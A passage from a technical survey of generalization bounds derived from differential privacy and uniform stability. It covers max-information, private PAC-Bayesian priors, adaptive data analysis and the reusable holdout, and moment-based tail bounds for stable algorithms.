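The bound on k contains a product of ε and √log(1/δ), but completing the square absorbs it. The privacy term ε/4 does not grow as δ shrinks, and the remaining term is nearly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a hypothesis chosen in advance. At n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 0.0125 and 0.0276. With the 2015 constant, the same argument gives a privacy term of ε/2.

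Could the privacy term be smaller than ε/4? Not in general, at least for small ε. Take the earlier algorithm that returns noisy copies of coin-flip labels, and let it flip each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). It is then exactly ε-differentially private, and for large n its gap is close to

1/2 − 1/(1 + e^ε),

which is approximately ε/4 for small ε. At ε = 0.05 it is 0.012497, against a privacy term of 0.0125. The mutual information per label is also approximately ε²/8, so the leading term of the max-information bound can't have a smaller constant either.

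There is still a little to gain in the other term. Step 4 of the proof bounds the Rényi divergence between the joint and product distributions by D_α ≤ nαε²/8 for every α > 1. If we insert this into the Rényi inequality for p and choose the best α, the threshold becomes

η = √((ε/4 + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))² + log(2)/(2n)).

With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0392 instead of 0.0401, and at ε = 0 it equals Hoeffding's bound. Max-information is still more useful for approximate differential privacy, because D_α may then be infinite.

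### Rényi privacy and Gaussian noise

Practical training methods use Gaussian noise, so their natural guarantee is Rényi privacy. For an algorithm with Rényi privacy of order α and level ε, Lampert and colleagues show that k is at most the smaller of n(ε + log(1/β)/(α − 1)) and

v + 2√(v log(2/β)) + log(2/β)/(α − 1), where v = (n/8)(ε + log(8/β)/(α − 1))².

The expression in parentheses in v acts as an effective ε, much like the one in the conversion to approximate privacy. The bound holds for every positive β because a Rényi guarantee implies approximate privacy for arbitrarily small δ_dp, although a smaller δ_dp requires a larger ε.

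A bound that uses the Gaussian density itself is usually better still. With ν = n/(4σ²), the max-information of the Gaussian mechanism satisfies

k ≤ ν + (1/λ)[log(1/β) − log(1 − λ(1 + λ)ν)]

for every λ > 0 with λ(1 + λ)ν < 1. Take n = 10,000, σ = 100 and β = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Converting to approximate privacy with the standard noise formula and the best δ_dp gives about 26 nats. The Rényi theorem with the best α gives 20, and the Gaussian bound gives 12. When the noise is very small, the order can reverse.

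### Priors learned by private gradient descent

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the parameters against it. The private version, DP-SGD, scales down each example's gradient if it exceeds a maximum length, adds the gradients in the batch and applies the Gaussian mechanism to the sum. Any computation from these noisy sums is post-processing, so the max-information bound covers the intermediate parameters as well as the final ones.

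Lampert and colleagues use such networks inside a PAC-Bayesian bound. The ordinary version of this bound needs a prior π, a distribution over hypotheses chosen before seeing the data. Let ρ be any other distribution over hypotheses, called the posterior, which may depend on the data. Write L_S(ρ) and L(ρ) for the empirical and population risks averaged over hypotheses drawn from ρ, and let

kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

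With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

kl(L_S(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ)]/n,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The largest value of L(ρ) that satisfies the inequality is the bound on the risk. For a large network, a prior chosen without data tends to be so far from any good posterior that the bound is vacuous, meaning no better than 1.

Max-information makes it possible to learn the prior from the same examples, an approach that Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy developed in 2018 for pure privacy. Failure of the ordinary bound is an event about the sample and the prior. If we apply the ordinary bound with failure probability (δ/2)e^(−k), the transfer rule limits the actual failure probability to δ/2 + δ/2. The right-hand side becomes

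[KL(ρ‖π) + k + log(4√n/δ)]/n,

where k is the (δ/2)-approximate max-information between the sample and the prior. The guarantee concerns the average risk over draws from ρ, not the risk of a single drawn network.

In the experiments, the prior and posterior are Gaussian distributions over the network's parameters. DP-SGD learns the center of the prior, and a second, non-private stage then finds the posterior by minimizing the bound. The data are MNIST, with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of objects in ten classes. The failure probability is 0.05, which accounts for the choice among 100 settings for DP-SGD and ten prior variances.

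| Data and network | Prior | k (nats) | Training error | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million parameters | independent of the data | – | 0.104 | 0.325 |
| | DP-SGD, one pass | 1,381 | 0.163 | 0.273 |
| | DP-SGD, random batches | 1,224 | 0.144 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 parameters | independent of the data | – | 0.591 | 0.738 |
| | DP-SGD, random batches | 757 | 0.534 | 0.716 |
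| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million parameters | independent of the data | – | – | vacuous |
| | DP-SGD, random batches | 342 | 0.629 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million parameters | independent of the data | – | – | vacuous |
| | DP-SGD, random batches | 757 | 0.648 | 0.757 |

On MNIST, the data-independent prior allows a lower training error but leads to a much larger divergence. Its full complexity term, the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayesian inequality, is 0.136, compared with 0.025 for the best private prior. Max-information accounts for about four fifths of the 0.025. The version with random batches includes each image in each batch independently at random, which gives individual images stronger privacy and permits several passes over the data. The theorem designed for DP-SGD covers only a single pass over separate batches, so the results for random batches rely on the general Rényi theorem.

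The CIFAR-10 bounds are only weakly informative. An error bound of 0.757 guarantees an accuracy of just 24%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. The bound is the sum of the training error, 0.648, and an allowance for generalization, 0.109. Ordinary non-private networks misclassify only a few percent of CIFAR-10 test images. Lampert and colleagues call such bounds conservative and often loose, and warn against using them as a guide to practice.

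A simpler way to obtain a good prior is to train it on some of the examples and evaluate the PAC-Bayesian bound on the rest, which doesn't require privacy. Lampert and colleagues accept that this is valid, but object that the result is close to an ordinary test on held-out data and doesn't explain why the first stage of training avoided overfitting. Their own bound covers the whole process, but includes the extra term k/n. For a fixed level of privacy, k grows in proportion to n, so this term does not vanish as the data set grows. More data helps mainly by allowing the algorithm to add more noise without losing accuracy.

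## Differential privacy bounded directly, for adaptively chosen queries

The max-information bound covers an approximately private algorithm only when δ_dp is below δ/n. Arguments that bound the generalization gap directly tolerate a much larger δ_dp. They were developed because people reuse one data set many times and decide what to compute next after seeing earlier results.

### One sample, many questions

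Dwork and colleagues formalized this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). A mechanism holds a sample S of n independent draws from D. An analyst sends it a query φ, a function that assigns each example a number in [0, 1], and wants to know the population mean φ(D) = E[φ(Z)]. The mechanism can compute only the sample average φ(S), and its answer a may differ from φ(S). The analyst chooses each new query based on all the answers so far, for m queries in total. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer lies within η of its query's population mean.

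The loss of a hypothesis w is a query, φ(z) = ℓ(w, z), and the generalization gap of w is φ(D) − φ(S). The output W is now the transcript, the full list of queries and answers.

If the analyst fixes all m queries in advance, the mechanism can return the sample averages. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, n = log(2m/δ)/(2η²) examples are enough, so the required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of queries.

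A single adaptive query can make this fail. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 examples whose labels are fair coin flips and 1,000 predictors that guess at random, and asks for the exact sample accuracy of each predictor. With probability 95%, all 1,000 answers are within 0.073 of the true accuracy, 1/2. The analyst then reverses every predictor that scored below 1/2 and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. After the reversals, the predictors are right on about 51.3% of the sample on average, and the vote combines these small advantages to be right on about 79% of it. The vote is still right on only 50% of new examples, so if query 1,001 asks for the vote's accuracy, the exact sample answer is off by about 0.29.

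With fewer queries, the error of the vote is about √(m/n)/π, so the analyst can force an error of η with about 10η²n queries. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack with the same rate. If queries are answered exactly, the sample must therefore grow in proportion to m to keep the error below a fixed level.

### What privacy guarantees on average

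If the mechanism adds enough noise to make the transcript (ε, δ_dp)-differentially private, then any query φ that the analyst computes from the transcript is private too. A short argument credited to Frank McSherry bounds the average gap of such a query.

1. Replace the i-th example Zᵢ in S by a fresh draw. By privacy, the mean of φ(Zᵢ) when φ comes from the original sample is at most e^ε times its mean when φ comes from the altered sample, plus δ_dp.
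2. The altered sample doesn't contain Zᵢ, so Zᵢ is a new example for the query computed from it. The second mean is therefore E[φ(D)].
3. Averaging over i gives E[φ(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[φ(D)] + δ_dp. Since φ(D) ≤ 1, the sample average exceeds the population mean by at most e^ε − 1 + δ_dp on average. Applying the argument to 1 − φ gives the same bound in the other direction.

This bound holds only in expectation, and a small expected gap does not by itself imply a logarithmic tail, as the rare leaker example showed.

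### The monitor argument

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues avoid this obstacle by applying the expectation bound to a different algorithm, which they call a monitor. The monitor exists only in the proof, so it can use the true distribution D. It runs the original algorithm enough times that even a rare failure is likely to occur in at least one run.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a private algorithm returns a query with an absolute gap of at least 18ε with probability at least δ_dp/ε.

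1. Draw T = ε/δ_dp independent samples (rounding T down) and run the algorithm on each. At least one run fails with probability at least 1/2, so the expected largest absolute gap is at least 9ε.
2. The monitor selects one run at random, with weights proportional to exp(εn · gap). It counts each query φ and its reversal 1 − φ as separate candidates, so the sign of the gap doesn't matter. This selection rule is the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Changing one example affects only one run and moves its gap by at most 1/n, so the selection costs at most 2ε of privacy. The monitor as a whole is (3ε, δ_dp)-private.
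3. Now apply the expectation bound to the selected query and its own sample. The multiplicative factor enters once, because the monitor selects only one run, but the additive slack enters once per run. The expected gap is at most e^(3ε) − 1 + Tδ_dp, which is below 6.2ε for ε < 1/3.
4. The exponential mechanism selects a query whose expected gap is within log(2T)/(εn) of the largest. If n ≥ log(4ε/δ_dp)/ε², this loss is less than ε. The expected largest gap is therefore below 7.2ε, which contradicts step 1.

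(The published proof charges only ε for the selection, which is too little in general, but the theorem's constant of 18 still holds for averages of values in [0, 1].) The conclusion is that, for ε < 1/3, δ_dp < ε/4 and n ≥ log(4ε/δ_dp)/ε²,

P(|φ(D) − φ(S)| ≥ 18ε) < δ_dp/ε.

To reach a failure probability of δ, we set δ_dp = εδ, so that the monitor runs the algorithm about 1/δ times. Step 3 relies on the multiplicative form of privacy. If the output distributions on neighboring samples were close only in an additive sense, the whole bound would grow with T, and the argument would fail.

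For n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem allows δ_dp = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 500 times the limit for max-information. But the threshold is 0.9, and the largest possible gap is 1. Stronger privacy doesn't help much, because the condition on n rules out any ε below 0.039 and therefore any threshold below 0.70. In general, the smallest threshold is 18√(log(4/δ)/n). This has the same form as Hoeffding's bound for a hypothesis chosen in advance but is about 26 times as large.

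The ratio δ_dp/ε is optimal up to a constant. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues use an algorithm that divides the sample into 1/ε blocks, publishes each block independently with probability δ_dp, and returns the query that equals 1 on the published examples and 0 elsewhere. This algorithm is (0, δ_dp)-private. With continuous data, the query has population mean 0, but its sample average is at least ε if the algorithm publishes any block, which happens with probability at least δ_dp/(2ε).

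### From the gap to the answers

A second theorem bounds the error of the mechanism's answers. Suppose the transcript is (η/64, ηδ/32)-private and, with probability at least 1 − ηδ/16, every answer is within η/8 of its sample average. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within η of its population mean. Here the monitor selects the answer farthest from its population mean. This choice depends only on the transcripts and D, so it is post-processing and preserves the privacy guarantee.

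The number of queries, m, doesn't appear in this theorem because the monitor searches all the queries in all the runs at once, but it affects the required sample size n through the noise. With noise of size η on each answer, the privacy parameter of m answers is of order √m/(nη). The theorem requires this to be of order η, so n must be of order √m/η², up to logarithms. The 2014 analysis required √m/η^2.5.

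No mechanism can improve on the square root in general. A known lower bound shows that estimating m adaptive means to a small constant error takes at least on the order of √m examples. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) relies on this bound and also applies the transfer theorem to repeated tests on one benchmark. When the set of possible examples is finite, some mechanisms can answer exponentially many queries, but they are slow. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n² arbitrary queries.

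### Resampling the data after the answers

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, replace the monitor with a simpler thought experiment. After the interaction ends, they discard S and draw a new sample S′ from the posterior distribution of the sample given the transcript. By Bayes' rule, S′ has the same joint distribution with the transcript as S does. Any statement about how well the answers fit S therefore holds for S′ with the same probability.

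Write φ̄ for the posterior mean of a query, which is the average of φ(S′) given the transcript. The error of an answer has two parts:

|a − φ(D)| ≤ |a − φ̄| + |φ̄ − φ(D)|.

Accuracy on the sample is enough to bound the first part, without using privacy. Suppose all answers are within τ of the sample averages except with probability κ. Consider the query φ whose answer a is farthest from its posterior mean φ̄, and let X be the amount by which a − φ(S′) exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. X is at most 1 and is positive with probability at most κ, so its mean is at most κ. If a exceeds φ̄ by more than τ + c, the conditional mean of X given the transcript is above c. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most κ/c. The same argument applies to answers that are too low, and the two cases together still have probability at most κ/c.

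Privacy bounds the second part. Under pure privacy, seeing the transcript can multiply the probability that an example takes a given value by at most e^ε, so φ̄ differs from φ(D) by at most e^ε − 1, whatever the transcript. Under approximate privacy, for any d > 0, the difference is at most e^ε − 1 + 2d except with probability δ_dp/d.

Adding the parts gives the theorem of Jung and colleagues. For all c, d > 0, every answer is within

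τ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of its population mean, except with probability κ/c + δ_dp/d.

The terms κ/c and δ_dp/d come from Markov-type arguments, but they weaken the bound only slightly here. With Gaussian noise, making κ and δ_dp a thousand times smaller increases the error only through the square root of a logarithm, so the final error still grows like √log(1/δ).

The constants are far better than in the monitor theorem. There, an error of η requires ε = η/64 and a sample error of η/8. Here, ε and the sample error can each take up nearly half of η. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 adaptive queries, the mechanism adds Gaussian noise, and every answer must be within 0.1 of its population mean with probability 95%. The required sample sizes are:

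| Method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Monitor theorem with its published constants | 55 million |
| Exact answers, with fresh examples for each query | 6.4 million |
| Posterior resampling | 925,000 |
| Max-information, from the 2026 theorem for Rényi privacy | 185,000 |

The monitor theorem does worse here than naively splitting the data into 10,000 parts. Numerical optimization improves the theorem's constants, but Jung and colleagues find that their bound beats sample splitting at much smaller data sets than the optimized monitor theorem does.

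The last row applies the theorem of Lampert and colleagues to the transcript. It gives the best bound because its privacy term is about ε/4 instead of ε. The theorem requires δ_dp to be below a limit, but this hardly matters for Gaussian noise, so the direct theorems are better only for algorithms whose δ_dp is fixed and above that limit.

For pure privacy, Jung and colleagues replace the first Markov step with a martingale argument. At n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, their bound on the gap is 0.105, compared with 0.040 from max-information.

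The advantage of noisy answers over exact ones grows with m. For a million queries, the max-information bound requires about 2.1 million examples, while the voting attack defeats exact answers on any sample of fewer than about 10 million.

### Queries with small variance

All these bounds assume that a query's values spread over the full range from 0 to 1. Suppose a query measures the fraction of patients with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Its values have a standard deviation of only 0.032, so its sample average is more precise than the bounds assume. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (Shenfeld and Ligett, 2021) shows how to use this smaller standard deviation.

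Let K(z) be the Bayes factor of an example z: the probability, given the transcript so far, that a randomly chosen member of the sample equals z, divided by the probability of z under D. The average of K(Z) under D is 1, so the posterior mean of the next query satisfies

φ̄ − φ(D) = E[φ(Z)K(Z)] − E[φ(Z)] · E[K(Z)] = Cov(φ(Z), K(Z)).

Overfitting therefore requires both that past answers revealed something about the sample, which makes K vary, and that the new query is correlated with what they revealed. Even if the answers encoded the entire sample, an analyst who ignored that information would not overfit.

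The covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. Pure privacy keeps K within e^ε − 1 of 1 everywhere, so for the disease query at ε = 0.05 the posterior mean is off by at most 0.0016, whereas the bound that ignores variance is 0.051. But a private mechanism must still scale its noise to the range of the queries. Shenfeld and Ligett instead introduce a weaker stability condition, which measures how noticeable replacing one particular example with another would be, given the answers the mechanism actually returned. Like privacy, it lets an analyst add up the losses over many queries.

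Under this condition, ordinary Laplace or Gaussian noise provably protects adaptive queries from overfitting when the sample size scales with the variance of the queries instead of their squared range. The guarantee holds with high probability, but the mechanism needs a known upper bound on the variance.

The approach also covers unbounded queries with sub-Gaussian tails, such as the average of a normally distributed measurement. Differential privacy doesn't handle these naturally, because one extreme example could change the average by any amount. The resampling proof needs one change because it assumed that X is at most 1. Shenfeld and Ligett instead bound the mean of X by integrating the tail of the sample error, which works for errors of any size.

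### Analyses that are less than fully adaptive

*Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) combines a new private mechanism with the theorem of Bassily, Nissim and colleagues to get an error bound that depends on how the queries are related as well as how many there are. The earlier error was of order √(√m/n) for m queries, up to logarithms. The new bound replaces √m with a norm of the matrix that has one row per query. This norm never exceeds √m and can be much smaller when the queries are closely related. If all m queries are identical, it is at most 1.

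*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) considers the number of rounds in an analysis. The analyst chooses all the queries in a round before seeing any of that round's answers. Someone who knows the number of rounds can compute a bound on the error before running the analysis. However, exact answers can be unsafe even when there are few rounds, since the voting attack needs only two.

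### The reusable holdout

An analyst who only wants to check results on a holdout set can make far more queries. *Thresholdout*, an algorithm from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, compares a query's average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

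The analyst may use the training set freely, because only the holdout set needs privacy protection. The privacy loss depends on B, the number of queries that overfit the training set, and not on the total number of queries m. For answers accurate to within η, a holdout set of size n on the order of √B · log(m/δ)/η² is enough, up to a small logarithmic factor. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as B grows more slowly than n².

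Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes. The attributes were independent Gaussian noise and the labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was at least 1/√n in size on each. The analyst then combined the 500 of these with the largest training correlations into a classifier that weighted them equally.

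With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. By chance alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the filter, with an average correlation of about 0.015 on the holdout set, and together these correlations produce an apparent accuracy of 63%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

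When the analyst consulted the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%, within the threshold's tolerance of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, enough for the best possible classifier to reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy was again reliable.

The theorem does not cover these experiments. Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise, although their proof uses Laplace noise, and they added less noise than the proof requires. For 10,001 queries with values in [0, 1], an error of 0.04 and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem, with its published constants, requires about 13 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one.

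## Uniform stability: definition and upper bounds

Differential privacy excludes every deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data, but such an algorithm can be uniformly stable because uniform stability constrains only the loss. We assume throughout that the algorithm is deterministic, since randomized algorithms need separate treatment.

### Replacing or removing an example

An algorithm A is γ-uniformly stable if, for all samples s and s′ of size n that differ in one example, and for every test point z,

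|ℓ(A(s), z) − ℓ(A(s′), z)| ≤ γ.

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. If removing any one example changes the loss at every point by at most γ/2, then replacing one changes it by at most γ, because removing the example where s and s′ differ leaves the same n − 1 examples in both. Constants in the literature often differ by a factor of 2 for this reason.

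The definition covers every pair of neighboring samples, even those that the data distribution would almost never produce, and every test point, including the training examples. This rules out algorithms that fit all their training labels. If we replace the example (x, 0) with (x, 1), such an algorithm changes its prediction at x from 0 to 1, and the loss at (x, 0) rises from 0 to 1. So γ = 1 for any such algorithm, including the memorizer. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a stable algorithm has to accept some training errors.

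The 0–1 loss causes a similar problem. It can change only by 0 or 1, so a deterministic classifier has γ = 1 unless its predictions do not depend on the training data. The usual fix is to have the algorithm return a real number f(x) whose sign is the predicted label, and to use a loss that falls linearly from 1 at y·f(x) = 0 to 0 at y·f(x) = θ, where y = ±1 is the true label and θ > 0 is a chosen margin. If replacing an example changes f(x) by at most c, this loss changes by at most c/θ. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its population value also bounds the error rate.

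### The expected gap

As under differential privacy, exchanging a training example for a fresh one bounds the expected gap. Let Z′ be a new draw from D, independent of S, and let Sⁱ be the sample S with Zᵢ replaced by Z′. The expected population risk is E[ℓ(A(S), Z′)]. Exchanging the names of Zᵢ and Z′ shows that the expected loss on the i-th training example, E[ℓ(A(S), Zᵢ)], equals E[ℓ(A(Sⁱ), Z′)]. Subtracting and averaging over i gives

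E[gen(W, S)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), Z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), Z′)].

Each term compares the losses at one test point after training on neighboring samples, so it lies between −γ and γ. Hence |E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ γ.

The proof needs the loss to be stable only on average over the samples and the test point. The worst-case form of the definition matters for tail bounds.

### Regularized risk minimization

Let the hypothesis be a vector w in the unit ball, and let the loss be convex in w and 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving w by a distance d changes the loss by at most d. The algorithm returns the minimizer of

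F_S(w) = L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The second term, the regularizer, penalizes long vectors. It also makes F_S λ-strongly convex, so F_S exceeds its minimum by at least λd²/2 at distance d from its minimizer.

Let w minimize F_s and w′ minimize F_s′, where s and s′ differ in the i-th example, and let d = ‖w − w′‖. Strong convexity gives

F_s(w′) − F_s(w) ≥ λd²/2 and F_s′(w) − F_s′(w′) ≥ λd²/2.

When we add these inequalities, the regularizers and the losses on the n − 1 shared examples cancel. Only the losses on the two differing examples remain, each with weight 1/n, and each changes by at most d between w and w′. So λd² ≤ 2d/n, and

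γ ≤ d ≤ 2/(λn).

Feldman and Vondrák (2019) quote the same result with a constant of 4 in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a version for kernel methods, including ridge regression and support vector machines without a bias term, also with stability of order 1/(λn).

The regularizer can add up to λ/2 to the objective, so a large λ raises the loss. In expectation, the population risk of the output exceeds that of the best w by at most λ/2 + 2/(λn). This sum is smallest at λ = 2/√n, where it equals 2/√n. The best trade-off for the learner therefore has a stability bound of γ = 1/√n, which is much larger than 1/n.

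### Stochastic gradient descent

Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time, is stable when the loss is convex, 1-Lipschitz and H-smooth. A loss is H-smooth if its gradient changes by at most H times the distance moved. They compare two runs that start at the same point and train on samples differing only in example i. Feldman and Vondrák extend the argument to arbitrary batches and step sizes.

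1. At a step that uses any other example, both runs follow the gradient of the same function. If the step size is at most 2/H, such a step cannot move the two vectors farther apart.
2. At a step of size r that uses example i, the two gradients may point in opposite directions. Each has length at most 1, so the distance grows by at most 2r.
3. If the algorithm projects w back onto a convex set after a step, that does not increase the distance either.

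The final distance is at most twice the total size of the steps that used example i, and since the loss is 1-Lipschitz,

γ ≤ 2 · (largest total step size for any one example).

A single pass in a fixed order with steps of size 0.01 gives γ ≤ 0.02, and ten passes give γ ≤ 0.2. If the algorithm draws an example uniformly at random for each of T steps of size r, the expected distance is at most 2rT/n. The bound does not require the algorithm to come close to minimizing the training loss, so it also covers runs that stop early.

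Longer training fits the sample better but is less stable. For full gradient descent, which averages the gradients of all n examples at each step, γ is at most 2rT/n. With r = 1/H, the training loss ends within 2/(rT) of its minimum. Both bounds equal 2/√n when rT = √n, so this learner, too, works best with γ of order 1/√n.

### The classical tail bound

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain a tail bound by applying McDiarmid's inequality to the gap itself. When we replace one example,

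- the population risk L(W) changes by at most γ;
- the losses on the n − 1 other training examples change by at most γ each, which moves their contribution to L_S(W) by at most γ;
- the loss in the replaced position changes by at most 1, with weight 1/n.

The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + 1/n. Its mean is at most γ, so with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

η = γ + (2nγ + 1)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

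This is for losses in [0, 1]. If the loss ranges over [0, L] instead, L replaces the 1 in parentheses.

At γ = 0 the formula reduces to Hoeffding's one-sided bound. At γ = 1/n it is about three times as large, which gives 0.079 for n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. But at γ = 1/√n the factor 2nγ equals 2√n, and the threshold exceeds √(2 log(1/δ)), which is above 1 for every δ below 0.6, however large the sample is. The bound is therefore useless for both learners at their best settings.

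The classical bound on the generalization gap also loosens gradually as regularization weakens. A support vector machine with a penalty of λ‖f‖² and a kernel bounded by 1 has stability 1/(λn) in replacement form. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.037 for λ = 1, 0.26 for λ = 0.1 and 2.5 for λ = 0.01.

McDiarmid's inequality covers the case where all n examples shift the gap the same way by the full 2γ, which produces fluctuations of order γ√n. For 16 years nobody knew whether this could happen with a stable algorithm.

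### Private selection among many runs

Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, made the first improvement by adapting the monitor argument from differential privacy. The monitor privately selects a run with a large generalization gap from about 1/δ runs of the learning algorithm, which need not itself be private. One example can change a run's gap by up to 2γ + 1/n, so at privacy level ε the selected gap falls short of the largest by order (γ + 1/n) log(1/δ)/ε on average. Since each run is stable, the expected gap of the selected run is at most e^ε − 1 + γ. Setting ε to about √((2γ + 1/n) log(1/δ)) balances the shortfall against this bound.

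With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most

8√((2γ + 1/n) log(8/δ)).

At γ = 1/√n this bound falls like n^(−1/4), so it does go to zero. With λ chosen to suit the bound, the regularized learner's excess population risk is at most of order √log(1/δ)/n^(1/3). The expected excess is smaller, of order 1/√n.

The same work shows that the mean square of the gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. This suggested that the gap's true dependence on γ is linear, with no factor of √n and no square root. At n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, applying Chebyshev's inequality (Markov's inequality applied to the square) to this bound gives a threshold of 0.19, while every logarithmic bound discussed here is above 1 with its published constants. At δ = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's inequality gives a useless threshold of 42.

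### Smaller samples and narrower losses

A year later Feldman and Vondrák reached a term linear in γ, up to logarithms. We can split the sample into blocks of n′ examples, so that the gap is the average of the gaps on the blocks. If we hold the examples outside a block fixed, the block is a smaller learning problem with the same γ. McDiarmid's inequality on a block gives a bound of order γ√n′ + 1/√n′. This is smallest at n′ = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ, so splitting the sample already gives the same rate as the privacy argument.

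To go further, they also narrow the range of the loss. For a fixed test point z, the loss ℓ(A(S), z) is a stable function of S, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps it within about γ√n of its mean. Subtracting that mean for every z costs only an ordinary sampling error, and the proof then clips the few values that remain outside the window. The clipping is delicate, because it must neither bias the gap nor increase γ. With a narrower range, the block step works better, and smaller blocks in turn allow a narrower range. About log n rounds of this give a bound of order

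γ · log n · log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

This settled a conjecture about the regularized learner. With high probability, its population risk is within order log(n/δ)/√n of the best possible, which is close to the rate that holds in expectation.

### From moments to tails

The next two improvements bound moments of the gap instead of its tail. Write ‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p). Markov's inequality, applied to |X|^p, gives

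P(|X| > e‖X‖_p) ≤ e^(−p).

The right-hand side is δ when p = log(1/δ). So if ‖gen‖_p ≤ a√p + bp for every p ≥ 2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|gen(W, S)| ≤ e(a√log(1/δ) + b log(1/δ)).

This requires log(1/δ) ≥ 2, or δ below about 0.135. For larger δ we can use p = log(e²/δ). The first term corresponds to a Gaussian tail and the second to a heavier exponential tail. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) also prove the converse in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, so working with moments loses only a constant factor.

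In exchange, moments are easier to combine. They obey the triangle inequality, ‖X + Y‖_p ≤ ‖X‖_p + ‖Y‖_p, however X and Y depend on each other. Combining tail bounds for many dependent terms would require a union bound, which produced one of the logarithms in the previous result.

### Weakly interacting functions

Bousquet and colleagues reduce the problem to a question about independent variables in which no learning algorithm appears. With Sⁱ as before, let

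gᵢ(S) = E_Z′[L(A(Sⁱ)) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), Zᵢ)].

This is the i-th example's contribution to the gap, computed for a hypothesis that did not train on that example. Three properties follow.

- The sum of the gᵢ differs from n · gen(W, S) by at most 2γn, because replacing A(S) with A(Sⁱ) changes each of the two losses by at most γ.
- If we fix all the other examples and average over Zᵢ, gᵢ has mean zero, because Zᵢ is a fresh example for A(Sⁱ).
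- |gᵢ| is at most 1, and changing any other example moves gᵢ by at most 2γ.

The gᵢ are therefore nearly uncorrelated. For i ≠ j, the zero means let us subtract from gᵢ its value with Zⱼ replaced, and from gⱼ its value with Zᵢ replaced, without changing E[gᵢgⱼ]. Each difference is at most 2γ, so |E[gᵢgⱼ]| ≤ 4γ². The classical proof does not use this. Bousquet and colleagues point out that that proof would give the same bound if the parts of the gᵢ that depend on the other examples were all the same random variable.

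Their own proof groups the examples into blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n. Start from gᵢ and average out the other examples in stages, first those in i's block of size 2, then those in its block of size 4, until only the dependence on Zᵢ is left. Each stage changes gᵢ by a difference that we can control:

1. Going from blocks of size b to blocks of size 2b averages out b examples, each of which moves gᵢ by at most 2γ. By McDiarmid's inequality, the p-th moment of the difference is of order γ√(pb).
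2. With the examples outside a block of size b held fixed, the b differences that belong to the block are independent and have mean zero. Their sum has a moment of order √(pb) · γ√(pb) = pbγ.
3. There are n/b blocks, so by the triangle inequality the whole stage contributes order pnγ, whatever b is.

There are about log₂ n stages, which gives

‖gen‖_p ≤ 2γ + 24√2 · pγ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 4√(p/n),

and hence a tail bound of order γ · log n · log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n). One factor of log n remains. The mean-square bound has no such factor, and so Bousquet and colleagues asked whether it could be removed for higher moments as well.

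### Removing the last logarithm

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen answered the question in August 2026 in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Their proof handles all the interactions at once instead of scale by scale.

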